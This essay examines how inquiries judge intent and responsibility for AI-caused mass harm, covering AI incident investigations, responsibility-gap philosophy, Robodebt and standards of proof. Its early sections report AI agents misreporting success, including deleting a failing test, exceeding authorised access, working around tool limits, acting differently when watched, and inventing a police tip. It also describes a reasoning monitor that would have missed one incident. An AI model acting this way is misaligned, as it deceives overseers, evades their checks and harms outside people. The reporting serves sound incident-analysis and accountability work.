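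The test can also mislead. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the text's subject. An investigator who changes one input therefore has to check what other information the change might have given the system.

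There is a good case for treating all talk of a system's intentions as only a description of its behaviour. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so it seems to pass the test for intending warmth. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it fits best when a system acts like a rational agent with consistent goals. They also cite a warning by the researcher Murray Shanahan against applying words like "believes" and "intends" to AI. On this view, "the agent intended to divert the power" means only that it would have stopped if the factory had been supplied some other way, not that it was aware or guilty. If an inquiry reported a machine's intention without explaining this, readers might conclude that the machine was to blame.

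The description is still useful because it lets engineers predict that the agent will look for another source of power if they block the one it used. An inquiry can use "intend" in this limited sense if it says so. CX50 concerns only what humans intended, so its panel would not have to decide whether a machine has a mind.

### Logs, prompts and written reasoning

The action log, a timed record of a system's commands and messages, is usually the best evidence of what the system did, and it is more reliable than the system's own summary. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examines 8,600 real sessions with AI agents that write software. In around 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted a test that it failed to convert.

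Investigators also need the stored prompts and the system's permissions, because what the operators told the system can conflict with what they allowed it to do in practice. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. Every prompt included a statement that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the configuration error to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner.

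Many AI models also write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning may not reliably show whether they intended harm. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

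The change followed further work, mainly on the most serious incident, in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed. Researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. When questioned later, it acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, but 27% when researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

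Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The company says it still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. An investigator can treat the reasoning much like a suspect's statement and check it against the log. Automated checks may not be enough, since a monitoring program that read Mythos 5's reasoning accepted the claim that nothing was real and would have missed the incident.

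### Re-running the system

No investigator can return a colonel to the moment before he approved a strike, change one line in the file, and see what he does over a hundred attempts. An AI system allows something close to this. Anthropic's researchers cut the record of an incident at a chosen point, edited the evidence and let the model continue. The results for Mythos 5 were as follows:

| What the researchers added | What the model did |
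|---|---|
| Hints that the target was real | It mentioned this possibility far more often (88% of re-runs, up from about 11%), but still acted outside the exercise in about 45% |
| An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of re-runs |
| A reminder of which systems it could touch, just before it acted | It stopped in 90% of re-runs |
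| The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| No reminder | It never stopped |

If the model had gone ahead only because it thought the internet was simulated, strong hints that it was real should have made the model more cautious. The hints changed what it wrote but not what it did, which is why Anthropic now calls its behaviour reckless. The vague prompt mattered too, since the model usually stopped when it had recently been reminded of a clear limit. A badly stated instruction and a model's unwanted pursuit can both contribute to the same incident.

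Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The poor instructions explain more of its behaviour than of Mythos 5's.

A single re-run proves very little, because these systems don't do the same thing every time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, the chance that five re-runs would all be clean is:

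(34 ÷ 43)⁵ ≈ 0.31

Even ten re-runs would fail to reproduce the behaviour about 10% of the time. Good behaviour can also be a matter of chance. In another of the September incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it had identified the target as real, but it carried on in most re-runs.

Re-runs are also artificial. In longer ones, another AI model has to imitate the outside world's responses, and misbehaviour left in the earlier part of the record may encourage more of it. Systems may also act differently in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. A re-run could therefore make a system look more dangerous than it was. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but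 telling it what the test was for did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often its newest models treat a situation as a test, but gives little idea of how much this changes their behaviour.

### What investigators would need

To use these methods, investigators need the exact version of the system, its settings, the full prompts, the permissions in force at the time, the action log, any written reasoning, and enough computing power to re-run the system many times. Developers replace their models often, so somebody has to preserve the version involved as soon as a serious incident comes to light.

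They also need records from outside the incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An outside investigator given only the transcripts from the first search would not have known about the January incident.

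Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. This is a useful model for other investigations, but it depends on the developer's consent. An inquiry into mass deaths would need the legal power to demand the same material from a developer or army that did not want to share it.

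### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data and got around limits on one of their own tools. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that most of the cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. In those cases, the system pursued its assigned task in a way its operators did not want.

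The best-known case differs in that the system's instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the police's tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description. Its instructions did prohibit logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive.

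Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. If so, the main problem was a badly worded instruction. Nothing seems to have malfunctioned, and no restriction blocked the model. But a person doing the same job would know not to invent evidence about a murder, so the model's judgement was also poor. Researchers could test this explanation by re-running the task on a copy of the page, with and without a rule against submitting forms.

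The disclosed facts suggest that the model, the task design and the supervision all contributed, and Anthropic's remedies address all three. The model invented the sighting, and the company is changing its training. The task's designers sent the model to randomly chosen live websites, and the company has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. No monitor blocked the submission, and Anthropic has built tools that stopped all the described cases in testing. The task design looks like the most serious failure, because the same invented tip would have reached nobody if the model had been using an offline copy of the page.

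Citing TechCrunch, Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* says the company told the police on 7 October, though Anthropic's own report says 8 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says the police criticised a two-month delay in reporting. But their complaint, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, was about "detecting and reporting", and detection took nearly all of that time. The difference matters because late detection shows weak supervision, whereas a company that stays silent after detecting a problem may be hiding something. The police had not noticed the tip either, because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

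### Unintended but foreseen

Anthropic had some warning of all these actions. Its earlier risk report on Claude Mythos Preview said that the model "can sometimes employ concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success". Its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, had described milder forms of the reckless behaviour in the September incidents. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* added that models had exploited various configuration errors in its test environments but had not compromised any outside systems.

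After such publications, a developer can't easily say that it could not have foreseen a later departure from instructions, though it can still truthfully say that it did not intend one. Anthropic might reply that it foresaw the type of behaviour but not its severity. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this serious, and it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

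That reply is weaker if investigators describe the harm only in as much detail as somebody would have needed to prevent it. Anthropic itself believes that the September incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. That precaution would have worked however severe the model's behaviour was, so nobody needed to predict the details.

Whether a developer was reckless depends partly on how likely the system was to depart from its instructions. Known rates vary widely. The three incidents from Anthropic's first search involved six runs among about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly one in 23,500. In the British tests, the model took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The comparison is rough, because the first figure covers many models and tasks, while the second covers one model in a hacking exercise with internet access. But it shows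 why a low overall rate is a poor excuse for someone who removes the safeguards in a setting where departures are common. If that person knew the rate in that setting and had no good reason to take the risk, a finding of recklessness would be fair. Oblique intention would still require that they knew the harm was virtually certain.

Publishing a warning about an agent also affects how responsible the developer's customers are. A grid operator who has read that the agent sometimes works around restrictions, and still gives it control of the power supply, knows about the risk. An operator who never reads the warning may be negligent. If a developer publishes nothing in order to protect itself, an inquiry with access to its internal test results could still prove what it knew. Its silence would mainly help its customers, who could say that nobody had warned them.

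## Whether a mass harm can leave nobody responsible

In the cases so far, somebody usually had a warning, a duty or a choice that an investigator could examine. Some philosophers think AI systems will cause deaths for which no such person exists. They call this a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which some responsibility seems due although no person meets the conditions for bearing it. A landslide leaves no gap, because nobody expects to find a culprit. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, suggests that there is a gap if no one is responsible for what an AI system did, but a human who had done the same thing would have been.

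### The argument for a gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), made the argument about learning machines in general, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons. Their combined reasoning is roughly this:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Learning systems deprive the people who make and use them of this control and foresight.
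3. No person is therefore responsible for some of the harm that these systems cause.
4. The system can't be responsible either.
5. Some harms therefore leave nobody responsible.

Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it. He considers this the least we owe an enemy, and thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. On this premise, it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

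Matthias argues that the manual for an ordinary machine describes what it will do, so an operator who follows the manual takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. He then imagines a rover on Mars that photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole, though no operator steered it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover based its decision on what it had learned on Mars.

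According to Matthias, programmers lose control in stages. The author of a conventional program can read and correct every line, but someone who trains a neural network can only test how it behaves. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve, so its maker can't remove them all before release. Human supervision doesn't help if the machine is too fast for its supervisor or has better information.

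Many of today's AI models do not keep learning in this way after release, though their behaviour can still be hard to predict.

Sparrow's example is an aircraft, directed by AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has identified them correctly and has its reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. He considers three candidates for responsibility:

- *The programmers* may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. A system that makes its own choices will also make some that they could not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
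- *The commander* is responsible for artillery shells that go astray. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it.
- *The machine* could be responsible only if we could punish it. Sparrow thinks this would require it to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse.

He accepts that existing weapons are still like artillery, so he holds today's commanders responsible for them. His argument applies to future machines that are too independent to count as tools but are not moral agents. He thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would postpone the problem, but armies will want to drop that requirement as combat gets faster. A pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe already depends on a decision that somebody or something else made.

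### Control at the moment of harm

The first premise is too strong if it requires control at the moment of the harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He can't steer during the seizure, but he knew he might have one, weighed that risk against his wish to drive, and got into the car. The chapter argues that this is enough to make him responsible.

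Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating the use of such a system as delegation. The people who decided to hand a task to the system remain responsible for what it does, even after they can no longer control it or know what it is doing. They also deserve blame if their purpose did not justify the risk. On Porter's account, if a hospital delegates drug dosing to a system that saves hundreds of patients but unexpectedly kills one, the managers are responsible for that death but may not deserve blame. A factory manager who gives an AI agent access to the public grid to protect a week's output would have a much weaker defence.

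Both sides of the debate use the example of child soldiers. Sparrow points out that a child soldier can make decisions that the commanding officer doesn't control, yet is too young to bear full responsibility for them. He thinks AI weapons will be in the same position. The handbook chapter replies that if a child soldier kills civilians, we hold the officer responsible. This is true, but the officer did something seriously wrong by sending a child to fight, whereas a commander who uses a carefully tested weapon for a good reason has not. The example therefore shows that losing control doesn't excuse someone who was wrong to give it up, but it doesn't settle whether the careful commander is responsible.

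### Control over the risk

Himmelreich disputes the second premise, arguing that a commander who can't control which people an autonomous weapon attacks can still control the risk that it attacks the wrong ones. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order they could give such that, across all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would always occur if they gave the order and never occur if they didn't.

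Suppose an armed drone wrongly attacks someone on one patrol in a thousand, and a commander orders 2,000 patrols. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If she keeps the drones on the ground, the chance of harm is zero. She decides whether anybody faces this danger, even though she can't choose the victims or the day.

Matthias anticipated this kind of reply in a footnote. He says that knowing how often a machine works properly doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible for one. But people can be responsible for a risk without knowing who will suffer from it, as in the argument about Lavender's error rate.

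Himmelreich restricts his argument to commanders who have a real choice about deploying the weapon. If a commander's superiors would have replaced her with someone who launched the drones anyway, she doesn't meet his definition of control. He also addresses only control, not foresight.

In the handbook chapter, as in most of the legal tests, only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, and a commander knows, or ought to know, that an autonomous weapon could kill civilians. According to the chapter, a responsibility gap may still remain if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. For example, an AI system that controls a city's traffic lights might pass every reasonable test and then emit a pattern of radio signals that shuts down a hospital's ventilators. If no engineer had any reason to suspect a connection, the deaths may be nobody's fault.

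In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems, Oimann (2023) calls a case "hard" when no human acted intentionally or carelessly, and "easy" when someone uses the system as a tool for a crime, for example by programming it to attack civilians. Mass deaths are less likely than small accidents to be hard cases, because the more power people give a system over weapons, electricity or water, the harder it is for them to say that they could not have imagined it killing many people.

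### Whether the machine could be responsible

Few people dispute the fourth premise for current systems. The handbook chapter agrees with Sparrow that it makes no sense to blame something that blame can't affect, but it doesn't rule out that machines will one day feel pain. It describes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's nerve cells one at a time with microchips that do the same work. If the person still feels pain, then being made of silicon doesn't prevent something from feeling pain. Porter also thinks a machine could in principle become morally responsible.

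The possibility that a machine could become responsible for its actions would not help an investigator much. The people who armed it could still be responsible for their own actions, just as a general can share responsibility with the soldiers he sends.

### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI produces "responsibility abundance", in which many people are responsible and the difficulty is deciding how to deal with them all. He bases this on a form of responsibility that requires no fault. A person is *strictly answerable* for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. His main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but he owes the parents an explanation, even if all he can say is that he took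 every precaution.

If an autonomous lorry kills a child, Kiener suggests looking at everyone who was involved in developing and using it. Engineers wrote the software, testers looked for dangerous situations, compliance officers checked it against safety standards, and designers decided which warnings the user would see. All of them had some duty to prevent accidents, so each may have to answer for this one if their work contributed to it.

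This gives the relatives some of what Sparrow thinks they are owed. But someone can be answerable in Kiener's sense without deserving blame or punishment, so a court could hear from fifty answerable people and still have nobody to convict. Sparrow could say the gap he cares about remains.

The handbook chapter distinguishes a real gap, in which nobody is responsible, from the *problem of many hands*, in which several people are responsible but it is hard to tell who is responsible for what. Its example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crew member who should have closed the bow doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the ship had design faults. Investigators can reduce the problem of many hands by asking more questions and obtaining more records, but no amount of evidence will fill a real gap.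 An inquiry that declares a gap before examining everyone's part may have stopped too early.

### Gaps that may be worth accepting

Using an AI system isn't necessarily wrong even if it causes harms for which nobody is responsible. Suppose an army will wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign if humans choose every target, and an inquiry could find someone responsible for each death. The army will wrongly kill only 60 if an AI system chooses the targets, but nobody will be responsible for those deaths. Insisting on human choice would kill 40 more civilians so that someone could be blamed, which would be hard to justify to those 40 people.

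Defenders of Sparrow can reply that armies rarely know such numbers in advance. Commanders who can't be blamed also have less reason to keep deaths low, so deaths may rise above 60. These are good reasons to demand evidence before giving up responsibility, but they don't show that responsibility always matters more than saving lives.

The handbook chapter also expresses doubt that a gap would be a disaster. People hold wrongdoers responsible partly to prevent a recurrence and partly to affirm the victim's worth. A programmer may be able to repair the system so that the harm doesn't recur, and mourners can honour the dead at a funeral without a culprit. But somebody must have a duty to repair the system, and a family won't learn from a funeral why their child died. An explanation of the kind Kiener describes is therefore worth requiring even when nobody is to blame.

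The victims may also be owed money even if nobody is guilty, because a duty to compensate can rest on having caused the harm or on having benefited from the system that caused it. If an army saves its own soldiers' lives by using autonomous weapons, the state can reasonably pay the families of civilians whom those weapons kill by mistake. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

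### Command responsibility

Militaries have long had a rule for holding superiors responsible for what others do. Himmelreich quotes the US Army's declaration that "commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem because it already distributes responsibility.

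Criminal law is much narrower than the Army's declaration. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty of crimes by forces under his effective control only if he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them or refer them to the authorities. The knowledge test is stricter for civilian superiors, such as ministers, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

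This rule requires a crime by a subordinate, which limits its use when AI is involved. If Sparrow's aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers, the aircraft has no guilty state of mind in law, so there may be no crime for its commander to answer for. There may also be no crime if a human subordinate approves a target honestly believing it is military. Prosecutors would then have to charge the commander with a crime of his own, such as ordering an attack that he knew would hit civilians.

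Distance can also protect a commander from conviction. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, over murders, rapes and pillaging by his troops in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had misjudged what he could realistically have done about soldiers in another country. A minister who has delegated decisions to a ministry, a contractor and software could make a similar argument.

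### What an organisation knows

Command responsibility depends on what one superior knew, but in a large organisation the relevant facts may be spread across several people. An analyst may know that a record is ten years old, an officer may know that it will be used to target a missile, and a local employee may know that the building it describes is now a school. Anyone who knew all three facts would realise that the strike will kill children, but each person knows only one.

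Courts have disagreed about whether to combine several people's failures when deciding if a company is guilty. Prosecutors charged the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise* with manslaughter, but in 1990 the judge ordered its acquittal. Under English law, the company could be convicted only if at least one person senior enough to represent it was individually guilty, and prosecutors could not add several people's failures together. Such a rule favours large organisations, because their senior managers are usually furthest from the details.

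An American appeals court had taken the opposite approach in 1987, in a case about the Bank of New England's failure to report large cash withdrawals. It accepted that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. Otherwise a company could avoid knowing anything by dividing its work finely enough. But later American courts have been reluctant to find an intention to deceive by combining several employees' innocent beliefs. An organisation can be expected to pass on facts, so it is reasonable to add them up, but an intention requires somebody to have a goal.

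Britain has since reduced the need to find one guilty manager when people die. Under a law passed in 2007, an organisation commits corporate manslaughter if the way it managed its activities caused a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in that breach. The law covers government departments but exempts military combat. It punishes only the organisation, usually with a fine, which a department pays from public money.

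A CX50 panel could not establish intent by combining what different people knew, because the question is whether a human with nominal control intended the harm. The panel could find that a ministry's staff collectively had every fact needed to foresee a million deaths and still have to conclude that no person in charge intended them.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how these ideas work in a real bureaucracy. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated system to claim back welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The system followed fixed rules and did not learn, so it was not AI, and Matthias's argument about learning machines does not apply to it. But it replaced human judgement on a very large scale, and the people who approved it could say that others had misled them.

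A Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints its overview. The system compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, it divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight.

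Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She is out of work for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$500 in each. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the whole year, so the system assumes that she always earned A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, it would conclude that the government had overpaid her by A$450 in each fortnight out of work:

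13 × A$450 = A$5,850

With the scheme's 10% penalty, she would receive a demand for A$6,435 that she did not owe.

Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files for each year. They looked for an explanation, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, about 14 times as many as staff would have checked by hand. It left people to disprove their own debts, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Officials omitted the compliance team's telephone number from the letters so that people would have to reply online.

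In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact. The designers could therefore have expected the system to use averages for most of the others, some of whom had probably never received the letter. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

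### What ministers and officials knew

The Royal Commission traced the legal warning through the government:

- In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff there also warned that the resulting debts might be wrong.
- In February 2015, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, agreed on 20 February that officials should develop it and work on the necessary changes.
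- By 3 March, a proposal for Cabinet said that no new law was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it stated falsely that the way the government assessed income would stay the same.

The Royal Commission considered it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan had changed so fundamentally in those eleven days. It found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden. It also found that Morrison had failed in his responsibility to ensure Cabinet was properly informed, because he had read that the law would have to change and did not ask why the new proposal contradicted this.

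The department's lawyers knew about the legal problem, and somebody kept it out of the document Cabinet relied on, so the failure was not simply that knowledge was scattered across the organisation. A minister who saw only that document would have a good defence, but the defence is weaker for one who had also signed the February minute. Even then, showing that he deliberately ignored the contradiction takes more evidence than showing that he missed it.

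The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which examined more than 40 witnesses and published its findings in March 2026. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled the Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* adds that he knew about the 2014 advice. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme.

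The NACC cleared the other four of corruption, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports that the NACC attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026) said on his website that the NACC had rejected key findings of the Royal Commission and cleared him of misleading Cabinet. The two bodies seem to disagree about how far he could rely on his officials. But a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, so the NACC's conclusion doesn't show that he did his job properly.

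The NACC decided not to refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it didn't have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Some of their key admissions were inadmissible. Witnesses at NACC hearings can't refuse to answer because they might incriminate themselves, and in return prosecutors generally can't use their answers against them. Similarly, an inquiry into mass deaths may learn more about what officials knew if it compels them to speak, but doing so can make them harder to convict.

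The state paid compensation, but no individual was convicted. In 2019 the Federal Court ruled that the scheme was unlawful, and the government later cancelled all debts that relied on averaging. In 2020 it settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with about A$112 million in compensation. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement the following year, he said there was little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a massive blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

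The Royal Commission then uncovered much stronger evidence of what officials had known. The victims' lawyers used it to reopen the case, alleging that officials had deliberately or recklessly abused their powers. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the original amount.

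## How panels are instructed and how they reach a finding

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme and Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) examined some of the same officials and reached different conclusions, partly because they had different instructions. The Royal Commission had to explain how the scheme came about, while the NACC had to decide whether particular people had acted corruptly. A panel's findings on deaths involving AI will also depend on the question it is given, the evidence it can demand and how sure it has to be.

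### Four kinds of panel

The table uses the American safety board and British inquiries as examples. Other countries have similar bodies with different rules.

| Panel | Who appoints it | Powers to obtain evidence | Usual standard of proof | Can it assign blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | The president of the Human Rights Council, after member states vote to create it | None | Reasonable grounds to believe | Yes, to states and individuals, but it can't punish them |
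| Transport safety board (NTSB) | The US president, with the Senate's approval | Can demand documents and testimony, and examine wreckage | "Probable cause", with no published threshold | No |
| Public inquiry (UK) | A government minister | Can compel witnesses and documents | Usually the balance of probabilities | It can criticise people but not rule on their legal liability |
| Panel for a forecasting question | Whoever runs the question | None | Often unstated | Only if the question requires it |

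The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran shows how hard it is to investigate without legal powers. Iran has never let the mission into the country. By March 2026, the mission had sent the government 44 requests for information and received 12 replies, which did not include the underlying records it wanted. A UN hiring freeze also left it with about a fifth of its staff for several months. The mission acknowledged that it did not have enough information to make findings on some matters.

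The mission can still name people. It had earlier found that Ahmad Vahidi, a former interior minister, bore responsibility for violations of Iran's international obligations, "considering his role and authorities". The finding rests on the powers of his post, so it doesn't show what he intended.

Safety boards avoid assigning blame so that witnesses will speak openly. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that international aviation rules apply the same principle to near misses. The NTSB also lets manufacturers and operators take part in its investigations because they know their own equipment best. Involving the developer in the same way would be useful with a complicated AI system, though it would give the developer a chance to influence the technical account. But a safety board is a poor choice for deciding whether anyone intended the deaths.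 If an American transport accident looks like a deliberate crime, the FBI takes over as lead investigator.

A public inquiry can examine intention and force people to testify. Its main weakness is that the government decides whether to hold one and what it may investigate. Australia set up the Robodebt inquiry only after voters replaced the government that ran the scheme. An inquiry also has little power over a foreign army or developer.

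CX50 doesn't specify who sits on its panel, but some other questions in the list published by McCaslin and colleagues are more specific. NG30, about an AI arms race, requires a simple majority of "relevant experts". CQ30, about engineered pathogens, requires 60% of a panel to agree that a pathogen capable of threatening human extinction is or will be feasible, and 30% to agree that it could be cheap. VL70 requires more than half of a panel to "strongly agree" that AI is hard to make safe. The leaders of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, would nominate that panel's members.

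The best model for CX50 is JC30, a question about whether a US president believes in at least two popular conspiracy theories. If the president hasn't said so clearly, a panel from the National Academy of Sciences must decide by majority vote whether he or she "probably" or "definitely" believes in them. Like CX50, JC30 requires a panel to judge what is in someone's mind, but it also specifies who judges, how they vote and how sure they must be.

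### How sure a panel must be

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a body may state a finding. The main standards, from weakest to strongest, are:

- *Reasonable grounds to believe:* There is enough reliable and consistent information for a careful person to believe that something happened. Another careful person might still doubt it.
- *Balance of probabilities:* It is more likely than not that something happened. Most civil courts use this standard, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence.
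- *Clear and convincing evidence:* It is highly probable that something happened. American courts use this standard for some serious civil matters, such as fraud.
- *Beyond reasonable doubt:* The evidence leaves no other reasonable explanation. Criminal courts need this to convict. Commentators often put it at 90% or 95%, but courts generally refuse to give a number.

The ICC needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime to issue an arrest warrant, substantial grounds to send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. In 2009, its judges refused to include genocide in a warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, because an intention to destroy ethnic groups was not the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. The appeal judges ruled in 2010 that this test was too strict for an arrest warrant. Under the lower standard, the court found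 reasonable grounds to believe he had that intention and issued a second warrant that included genocide.

A panel can also apply different standards of proof to different people. In 2016, a British inquiry reported on the murder of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer poisoned in London in 2006. Its chairman was "sure", meaning to the criminal standard, that two men had poisoned Litvinenko. He found only that President Putin had "probably" approved the operation, which Russia denies. An inquiry into an AI disaster could do the same, since it will often have better evidence about the operator than about the minister.

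Findings that depend on several facts need particular care. Suppose an officer was reckless only if a warning reached him and he understood it. If a panel thinks each of these is 70% likely, and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is:

0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

Each fact passes the balance of probabilities, but the finding of recklessness does not.

CX50 has a further complication because its panel must find that the deaths were *not* intended, which is different from failing to prove that anyone intended them. The table shows how the result changes with the panel's rule, taking "sure" to mean 95%.

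| Chance that someone in charge intended the deaths | Panel must think it more likely than not that nobody did | Panel must be sure that nobody did | Panel assumes that nobody did unless it is sure that someone did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Condition holds | Condition holds | Condition holds |
| 30% | Condition holds | Condition fails | Condition holds |
| 80% | Condition fails | Condition fails | Condition holds |

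The third rule suits a criminal trial, where it protects the accused. It would be a bad rule for CX50, because a panel that thought a government had probably planned the killings would still have to call them unintended. CX50's wording fits either of the other two rules.

A large number of suspects makes this harder. Suppose 14 officials had nominal control, and the panel is 95% sure about each of them that he or she did not intend the deaths. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of them did is:

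0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49%

The panel could clear each official and still think it slightly more likely than not that at least one was guilty. In practice, the officials' chances of guilt are rarely independent, because officials who plan a massacre usually plan it together. A panel should therefore judge the group as a whole as well as each person in it.

### Other forecasting questions

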